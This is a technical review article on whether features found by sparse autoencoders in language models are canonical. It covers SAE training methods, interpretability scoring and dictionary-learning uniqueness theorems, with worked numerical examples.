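# Are the features found by sparse autoencoders canonical? Uniqueness, completeness and the decomposition of decoder directions

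## Sparse autoencoders and what it would mean for their features to be canonical

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of these directions have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one that is active on Arabic script and another that is active on DNA sequences. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They build on decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

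Such a dictionary might list the parts from which the model builds its representations, or it might be just one convenient way of dividing up the activity, which another training run would have divided differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of set canonical, meaning that its units are unique, complete and atomic, and they doubt that SAEs find one. Whether SAEs do matters to anyone who wants to say that a model "has" a certain concept, or that a list of its concepts is complete.

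### Activations, directions and neurons

When a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much SAE research, has activation vectors of 768 numbers, so each token corresponds to a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers in fixed proportions.

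The working assumption behind SAEs is that a model stores a property of the text as a direction and the strength of the property as a distance along it. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. If the hypothesis holds, the vector for that headline is roughly a weighted sum of a tennis direction, a Djokovic direction, an England direction, and so on.

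Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A common convention counts two directions as a match above 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. That sounds lax, but in 768 dimensions two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.7 is far from anything that chance would produce.

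A single neuron, which is one entry of the list, usually doesn't have one clear meaning. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an older vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic.

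A likely cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, spread across many neurons. The directions then have to overlap, but they can do so with little interference because any one passage has few of the properties. For example, hardly any text is both Korean prose and an HTTP request. Knowing that only a few directions are active makes it possible in principle to work out which ones from the activation vector, a problem mathematicians call compressed sensing. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues also trained models with so few active neurons that superposition could not arise, and individual neurons still mixed topics. A neuron that covers two topics ambiguously can reduce a language model's prediction error more than one that covers a single topic cleanly.

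### The equations, with one input run through them

An SAE searches for the hidden directions without any labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each entry of $f(x)$, together with its column, is a latent, and the column is the latent's decoder direction. The number of latents is the dictionary size. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active per input.

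A latent is an entry in a dictionary, which a researcher can inspect, whereas a feature is a property of the input that the model is supposed to represent. Many papers use "feature" for both, which implicitly assumes that the two coincide.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. $S$ is larger when more latents are active or when their activations are stronger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on $S$.

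Suppose an autoencoder receives the input x = (3, 4) and has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder weights equal the decoder directions, its decoder bias is zero, and its encoder biases are (0, 0, −6). Before ReLU, the latents have the values 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 6 = −1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the latent values become (3, 4, 0). The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), which reconstructs x exactly. If S is the sum of the latent values and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

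Changing the encoder biases to (−3, −4, 0) makes the latents (0, 0, 5). The reconstruction, 5 × (0.6, 0.8), is again exactly (3, 4), and the loss falls to 0.5.

So one dictionary can hold two perfect descriptions of the same vector, and the loss is lower for the one with fewer active latents. If (1, 0) stands for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", the lower-loss description uses a single "blue square" latent. Leask and colleagues give a larger example with three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover it, but a dictionary with room for nine can hold one latent per combination and describe every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two. Researchers call this composition. Training is working as intended when it happens, because composition lowers the loss.

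### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The loss does not specify how to keep most latents at zero. Four methods are in common use, and Leask and colleagues compare them in an appendix.

The worked example uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, so S is the sum of the latent values. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but a count provides no gradient for training to follow. The L1 penalty does provide one, but it also makes every active latent weaker than it should be. In the example, the loss for the "blue square" latent is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5. Training could also lower the penalty just by making decoder directions longer and latent values smaller, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at one.

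TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each input. With all biases at zero, the encoder in the example returns 3, 4 and 5, and k = 1 keeps only the 5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to GPT-2 and GPT-4. An extra loss term trains "dead" latents, which never fire, to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries.

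Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by ranking latent values across a batch of inputs. With a batch of 4,096 and k = 32, the method keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch, so the number of latents can vary by input. Some inputs in their tests used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the result for one input does not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

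JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 would turn 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 0 and 5. Its penalty counts active latents, and training uses an approximate gradient of that count. The experimenter cannot choose L0 directly, however, and has to try several penalty strengths to see which comes closest to the target.

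Two SAEs with different L0 solve different optimization problems, so a mismatch between their dictionaries is weak evidence about whether either problem has a single solution.

### How researchers read a latent

An SAE does not label its latents. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages on which the latent is most active. These top examples can make a latent look more specific than it is. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent is active. The share is 98% where the latent is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active.

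Since dictionaries can hold millions of latents, language models now do most of the interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show a model 40 short passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe what they share. Descriptions based only on the top examples are specific but miss the weaker activations, while those based on an even spread over the whole activation range can be too broad to mean much.

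Another language model then tests the description. In detection scoring, it reads the description and a mix of passages, and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. The two methods catch different mistakes. For example, if a latent fires on the word "return" only in financial news, the description "the word return" would do well at fuzzing but worse at detection, because it has the right token but leaves out the context. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the model predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values.

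The choice of passages also affects the score. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, gives the judge 14 passages per latent: ten random ones, two with the highest activation and two drawn in proportion to activation. If the latent doesn't activate on the random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would be right ten times out of 14. Using only random passages would make this problem worse. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in ten thousand. A random sample would probably contain neither, so the test could not show that a description mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. The score also depends on how the description was produced, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out, so a low score may reflect a poor description of a clear latent.

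### Unique, complete, atomic

Each of these scores applies to a single latent, but calling features canonical is a claim about the whole set. Zhang and Wang make the general point that monosemanticity, the property of responding to one coherent concept, describes individual latents and does not specify what the whole set should look like.

A dictionary is unique if no equally good alternative exists, apart from trivial changes such as listing the latents in another order. It would count against uniqueness if two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings reconstructed them equally well, but many latents of one had no match in the other. Researchers have seen this after changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. The data alone can also rule out uniqueness. If two features always occur together, no reconstruction-based training objective can reliably separate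 them without further assumptions, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an SAE does not reveal "the" unique feature basis.

A dictionary is complete if it has a latent for everything the model represents at that point. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary improves a smaller one, that is evidence that the smaller one was incomplete. This is the idea behind a technique called stitching. Another sign of incompleteness is that the model performs worse when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. With the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit, and with 131,072 latents it kept 94.5%. They warn against reading such figures as the share of features found, because they expect a long tail in which each further gain takes more latents than the last. It is therefore easy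 to show that a dictionary is incomplete but nearly impossible to show that it is complete, since a larger one might always reveal something new.

A latent is atomic if it does not divide into simpler features. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so a decomposition counts against atomicity only if it splits the decoder direction into a *few* other directions, each with its own interpretation that fits that of the original latent. Leask and colleagues look for such decompositions with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE.

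A monosemantic latent is not necessarily atomic, though people often confuse the two properties. The forum post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* gives the example of a latent that fires only on red triangles. It is monosemantic but not atomic, because "red triangle" divides into "red" and "triangle". Such a latent would get an excellent interpretability score, so a high score is not evidence of atomicity. The post also gives a reason to expect such latents. A model that represents Albert Einstein presumably also represents being German and being a physicist. Since Einstein always has both properties, the sparsest solution is a single Einstein latent whose direction already contains them.

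"Atomic" also has a weaker sense. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if an explainer uses it without breaking it down further, at whatever level of detail the explainer has chosen. A "red triangle" latent could be atomic in this sense, though not in Leask and colleagues' sense.

A dictionary can have one of the three properties without having the others, so evidence against one is not evidence against the other two. If every training run returned the same nine coloured shapes, the dictionary would be unique but still not atomic. If two quite different dictionaries both reconstructed everything, each would be complete but neither would be unique.

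### Agreement between runs and agreement with the model

Even if every run returned the same dictionary, it might describe the text more than the model, because activations reflect the statistics of the text that produced them. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the resulting activations. They found many latents for single tokens, and others that fired on arbitrary-looking subsets of code or LaTeX and had no sensible interpretation they could find. The trained model evidently adds structure that doesn't come from the text alone.

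Their better evidence comes from latents' effects on the model's output. The output isn't used to train an SAE, so the training cannot explain why a latent affects the output in a sensible way. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

Two latents can fire on nearly the same tokens and still have different effects on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their model from different seeds and compared the latents of each. One pair fired on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE, and their activations had a correlation of 0.98, yet their effects across the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both latents did promote the one token that mattered, the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and they regard the other differences as noise on words to which the model already gave very low probability. That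 explanation is plausible, but whether two latents count as the same still depends heavily on the measure used to compare them.

Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features are canonical either, because SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found SAEs that reconstruct a model's activations almost as well as a reference SAE trained on far more data, but share only a small part of its latents.

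### Where the hope came from

The idea that SAEs might find the model's own units took shape in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared that October, shortly after *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which independently used the same method. Both reported latents much easier to interpret than neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* also compared the whole dictionary across its two copies of the model. The median latent had a counterpart in the other copy with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that the latents "have some existence beyond individual models", but they stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of features.

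The same paper contains the first well-known account of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad one. Its example is base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Two of the three were easy to interpret: one fired mostly on letters within base64 strings and the other on digits. Distinguishing digits from letters helps predict the next token because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so a digit token is never followed by another. The third latent was harder to interpret, but when the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired, they found ordinary text.

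To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary had no size limit, which would mean that the latents are not arbitrary. In their account, these "true features" form tight clusters, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. A small dictionary would then be a summary of a large one, and the exact size would matter less than it seems to. In their data, however, latents merged as well as split as dictionaries grew, so the pattern was not a simple tree.

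In 2024 researchers scaled sparse autoencoders up to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger dictionaries split familiar latents into finer ones and also added new ones. Leask and colleagues cite the Claude work for latents that respond to particular chemical elements, which a smaller dictionary had not represented at all. Splitting is consistent with the smaller dictionary being a summary of the larger one, but the missing elements mean that the summary was incomplete. If larger dictionaries keep adding latents for things that smaller ones missed, they might be converging on the true features, or they might simply have room for more combinations.

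### Three expectations

Some researchers expect that atoms exist and that SAEs can recover them. Peng and colleagues write the model's representation as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the atomic directions and $z(x)$, which is mostly zeros, gives the amount of each. On their theory, an SAE of limited size learns the atoms that are most common in its training data, and a larger one also learns rarer atoms. Dictionaries would then differ mostly in how many of the rarer atoms they include. The theory also implies that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should come back when the dictionary is larger still, although splitting seems to contradict this.

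Others expect an SAE to give one useful decomposition among several. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. The forum post makes a comparison with biology and chemistry, where cells and molecules are both real and the right level depends on the question. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The features don't need to be canonical for this, because a useful hypothesis remains useful even if another run would have suggested a different one.

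Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, propose that for many latents, a subspace (a flat region of lower dimension inside the activation space) recurs from run to run rather than the individual direction. When a latent fails to reappear, its direction may be absent from the new dictionary, or the new dictionary may cover the same subspace with different directions. For example, suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so at the usual threshold of 0.7 the runs have no latents in common, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

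## Mathematical conditions for a unique set of features

If two training runs cover the same subspace with different directions, more data may or may not determine which directions are right. Mathematicians studied this question as dictionary learning well before SAEs existed.

### The dictionary learning problem

Suppose that every activation vector has the form

$$x = Az.$$

Each column of $A$ is the direction of one feature. The code $z$ of an activation vector $x$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The task is to find both $A$ and the codes from the activation vectors alone.

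The data never determine the features completely, because reordering the features, or doubling the length of a direction while halving its activations, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore count a solution as unique if every other matrix that reproduces the data with $k$-sparse codes has the same columns, reordered and rescaled. If all directions have length one and all activations are positive, only the order is undetermined, and the solution is "unique up to permutation". Directions and activations are identifiable if the data determine them up to such reordering and rescaling.

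Even when $A$ is known, a vector can have more than one code. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) defines the spark of $A$ as the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector has two $k$-sparse codes. If $z$ and $z'$ are $k$-sparse codes of the same vector, then $A(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If $z$ and $z'$ were different, some $2k$ or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption about the spark.

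The earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with up to two are not. For example, (3, 4) had two perfect descriptions. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, so in principle $k$ could go up to 384. But computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, so checking it for a large dictionary is impractical.

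### The restricted isometry property

The spark condition also ignores noise. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, yet a tiny error in $x$ would be enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that deals with this. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Az\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. If it does so for differences between codes as well, codes that are far apart produce activation vectors that are far apart.

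For example, take two unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7. The code (1, −1) has squared length 2, but the vector it produces has squared length 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. The ratio is 0.3, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.7. If the two directions were at right angles, $\delta$ could be zero.

This property is no easier to verify than the spark, since it concerns every combination of active latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than $10^{96}$ different sets of 40. However, random directions satisfy the property with high probability even when they exponentially outnumber the dimensions, which is why superposition can work. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that a layer can hold exponentially many features in a form that later layers can easily read.

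It's less clear why the directions in a trained network should be this well behaved. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a partial answer for classifiers. If the true projection from features to the classifier's output has a spark above $2k$, the part of the learned representation that the classifier uses has the same spark, so its sparse codes are unique. But the theorem assumes, and does not prove, that the true projection has such a spark.

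### Why features must occur in varied combinations

When $A$ is unknown, Hillar and Sommer show that the same spark condition is enough, provided that the data contain the right mix of codes. To see why, suppose two features are active at a time. Inputs with features 1 and 2 fill out a plane containing both directions, while inputs with features 1 and 3 fill out another plane. The two planes meet in a single line, which gives the direction of feature 1 even though no single input is enough to determine it.

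If features 1 and 2 always fire together, there is no second plane to intersect with. Let their directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and take two inputs, (1, 4) and (4, 1). The directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2) describe both inputs equally well:

$$(1,4) = 2\,(2,-1) + 3\,(-1,2), \qquad (4,1) = 3\,(2,-1) + 2\,(-1,2).$$

Both dictionaries use two latents per input, and all activations are positive. The same is true for any other positive mixture of the two features, so more data of this kind would not help to tell the dictionaries apart. The data determine the plane spanned by the two features but not the feature directions within it. If the two features also kept a constant ratio, the data would determine only a line, and a single latent could represent both.

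Not every combination of features has to occur in the data. Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for $m$ features taken $k$ at a time, which is 4,050 for ten features taken two at a time. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that a set of combinations is enough if, for each feature, some of the combinations have only that feature in common. For ten features, the ten neighbouring pairs around a ring are enough, and their formula gives 460 examples. They also prove a version for noisy data, in which small errors in the data lead to small errors in the dictionary.

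These results do not automatically carry over to SAEs. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive the classical result and note that the usual SAE model, with sparse codes and a linear decoder, lacks the guarantee. Nothing in the model keeps the spark of the decoder high, so one would have to check it after training.

### The atomic theory

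The classical theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Nobody knows how many features a model has, so it is more useful to ask whether a smaller or sparser dictionary could do just as well. Peng and colleagues study this question by postulating that the model's representation is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$ for every input, with $M$ atomic directions of length one, at most $K$ of them active at a time, and positive activations. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry property, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

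Under Theorem 1, a dictionary that describes every input exactly must be the atomic dictionary, up to the order of its entries, if it meets any of three conditions: it has the same size and sparsity as the atomic dictionary; it needs fewer active entries per input; or it is smaller and needs fewer than $2K$ active entries per input. Here $K$ is the maximum number of atoms needed for any input. So if $K = 32$, no dictionary can describe every input exactly with at most 31 active entries, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 64 for some input to do so.

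For almost every choice of directions, shrinking the dictionary increases the number of active entries that some inputs require by much more even than this. A further theorem in the paper's appendix implies that removing a tenth of the dictionary's entries in a 3,072-dimensional space would result in at least 309 active entries for some inputs.

The theorem requires inputs in which every set of $K$ atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary freely enough not to fall into a few lower-dimensional slices. The nine coloured-shape latents in Leask and colleagues' example describe each shape with one latent instead of two, but they don't contradict the theorem, because a shape in that example is either blue or not blue. If blueness and squareness varied in strength independently, describing each blue square with one latent would require a separate latent for every ratio between them, and no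 finite dictionary would have enough.

This is a demanding assumption about language. It rules out any feature that implies another, as "jazz" implies "music", because it requires the first to sometimes occur without the second. It also requires combinations of features that are unlikely to appear in any text.

#### Recovering the common atoms first

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct only approximately. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

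$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

"Recovers" here means that at least one latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on factors such as how close the match must be, but not on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms.

The quantity $T(m)$ appears because one possible dictionary keeps only the $m$ most common atoms, and its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that the trained dictionary comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss, so its error can't be much larger than $K\,T(m)$. If it got a common atom wrong, the errors on the inputs containing that atom would together exceed this limit. The proof shows that a dictionary with a small enough error must reproduce the subspaces that groups of atoms span, and it finds the individual atoms by intersecting those subspaces.

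The assumptions about the data are milder than in Theorem 1. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other, and activation strengths must be spread out. Each input must still have exactly $K$ active atoms.

Suppose the probabilities follow a power law with exponent 2, so that $p_i = c/i^2$. For a dictionary of 10,000 latents, $T(m)$ is about $c/10{,}000$, so the condition becomes $i^2 \le 10{,}000/C$, or $i \le 100/\sqrt{C}$. The guarantee therefore covers about 100 atoms, up to the constant factor $1/\sqrt{C}$. With a million latents, it would cover about 1,000 atoms, up to the same factor, which is ten times as many but a tenth as large a share of the dictionary.

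The proof builds the constant $C$ from a chain of very small numbers, and its choices make $C$ larger than $10^{180}$ when each input has eight active atoms. As stated, the guarantee then covers no atoms in any dictionary that anyone could train. Peng and colleagues call their guarantees fairly weak and do not try to optimise them. The theorem is more useful for understanding which atoms come first than for estimating how many are covered.

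Their simulations recover far more atoms than the theorem's formula would give without the constant, which is about 17 for 2,048 latents. They generated data in 512 dimensions from up to 4,096 known atoms, eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. With an exponent of 1.6, about 94 to 96% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger one. In tests on two real embedding models, many latents also persisted as dictionaries grew.

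#### Parents and children

A feature such as "music" is active whenever "jazz" is, which violates the assumptions of Theorem 2. Theorem 3 extends the result to families of one parent and two children. In each active family, the parent and exactly one child are active. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers all three members if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor),$$

where $p_i$ is now the probability that the family is active and $T$ sums over the less common families. The division by three is there because each family takes up three latents.

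The guarantee covers when the latents fire but not their exact directions, because a change in a child's direction can be offset by a change in its parent's without affecting which inputs activate either. The prediction that a broad latent lost to splitting returns in a larger dictionary comes from this theorem.

Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They verified the results in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

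### Identifiability from run to run

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compares two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, without assuming that true features exist. The model is nearly identifiable if, after reordering the latents and flipping some signs, the two dictionaries are within a distance $\epsilon_D$ of each other and the codes for almost every input are within $\epsilon_z$. The definition doesn't limit these distances, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how small they are.

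Agreement of this kind is only a minimum requirement, since two runs that find different mechanisms can't both have found the true one. The definition is useful because researchers can test it on real activations, where nobody knows the true features.

#### The same dictionary with different codes

Theorem 3.2 shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee unique codes. Suppose a dictionary includes latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The vector (4, 5) can then be written as 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) or as 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2). Both codes reconstruct the vector perfectly with two active latents, but they share no latents. Two encoders with the same decoder could therefore use different latents for every vector in this plane. TopK training would not favor either code, but an L1 penalty would favor the second, because its activations sum to about 6.7 once all directions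 are scaled to length one, compared with 9 for the first.

The paper's abstract presents this as showing that SAEs are highly unstable, which is more than the theorem proves. The proof constructs one dictionary whose directions all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, but does not show that training tends to produce such dictionaries.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports a more optimistic result, that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has a spark above $2k$. This follows only if the encoder recovers every possible $k$-sparse code from its reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction of the training data is not enough, because Nelson and colleagues' dictionary can achieve that with a spark of 3 or less.

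#### Conditions under which the runs agree

To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues use an approximate restricted isometry property. They require it only for sets that combine the latents active on one input in the data with those active on another, not for every possible combination of latents. The property can therefore be estimated from samples, but any guarantee holds only for data like the training data.

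By Theorem 3.6, two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy this property, both reconstruct every input well, and the codes are varied enough. Varied enough means that each latent is the only one shared by some pair of observed active sets, as in the argument about intersecting planes, and that the activations within each set fill a region of nonzero volume. The differences between the two SAEs go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

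Nelson and colleagues found a gap in their proof after the paper's acceptance, while formalising it in Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share an active set in *both* SAEs, but their original assumption about varied activations guaranteed this for only one. They replaced it with the condition on volume. Lean has checked the main argument, but the step that derives the varied batch from the new assumption is still an ordinary written proof.

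The theorem also requires much smaller reconstruction errors than SAEs achieve. Its limit on the error shrinks as $k$ grows. For inputs of length one and 40 active latents, the limit is below 0.01 even with the most favourable values of the other constants. A standard TopK SAE in the paper's experiments has an average squared error of 0.166 on a language model, so its typical error is about 0.4. SAEs with errors above the limit may still agree, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, but the theorem would not explain their agreement.

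#### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the TopK SAE in two ways. Ordinary SAEs often use two latents for a direction and its opposite. The iSAE's AbsTopK activation function lets one latent represent both, by keeping the $k$ values that are largest in magnitude, including negative ones. An additional loss term pushes latents that are likely to be active together towards right angles with each other. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

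They trained several copies of each model from different seeds, with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$. To compare two copies, they paired the latents by cosine similarity and measured the average cosine of the pairs. They also measured the overlap between active latents: the number active in both copies divided by the number active in either.

On synthetic data with randomly chosen true directions, the overlap rose from 0.113 for TopK to 0.997 for iSAE-ME, and the squared error fell from 0.447 to 0.001. But the comparison favours the new models, because the synthetic features can be negative as well as positive. A TopK SAE would need two latents for each of the 4,096 features, and it has only 4,096 latents in total.

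The results on real activations are mixed. Nelson and colleagues used a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, a vision model.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active latents | Distance between codes | Cosine of paired directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
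| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.807 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents. Two iSAE runs share about 28, but their error is slightly higher. iSAE-ME cuts the error by 11 to 12%, but its active latents and directions match less closely across runs than those of TopK. On Pythia, the largest gain in stability came from allowing negative activations, and the added loss term reversed part of that gain.

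The changes made little difference to how well the latents predict known concepts. On SAEBench's probing test for Pythia, accuracy was 0.909 for TopK, 0.907 for iSAE and 0.908 for iSAE-ME. TopK did better than both iSAE and iSAE-ME at removing spurious correlations.

### How well the assumptions fit real SAEs

No theorem of this kind can establish that a language model has atomic features. Peng and colleagues make this point, and add that Theorem 1 has such a strong conclusion that some readers may doubt the linear representation hypothesis instead. But if two SAEs disagree where a theorem predicts agreement, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false for them. The disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

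Exact linearity is the most basic assumption. It allows no error, yet SAEs trained on real activations leave a good deal unexplained, and some features may take up more than one dimension. Garfinkle and Hillar's result tolerates small noise, but nobody knows whether the unexplained part is noise or structure that the linear model misses. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) avoids the problem by studying the best dictionary for any data, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. This means there are no true features to recover. The paper also describes a recent proof that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and whose directions never have a positive cosine with one another. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, so the proof doesn't cover heavy superposition.

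The theorems also assume that the sparsity is known. Theorem 2 requires the SAE's $k$ to equal the true number of active atoms, and that number to be the same for every input, from a one-line headline to a dense technical passage. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest some leeway in the choice of $k$. Setting $k$ far too low did the most damage to activations. Latents in different dictionaries could then keep similar directions while firing on different inputs.

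Near-optimal training is another assumption that can fail. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on synthetic data with a known dictionary, and none recovered the whole dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but a typical latent's best cosine similarity with a true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes had about ten times too many active latents. This shows that training with a sparsity penalty can reach a solution far from the one the theorems describe, even when reconstruction error is low. It doesn't contradict the recovery principle, which applies only to codes of the correct sparsity.

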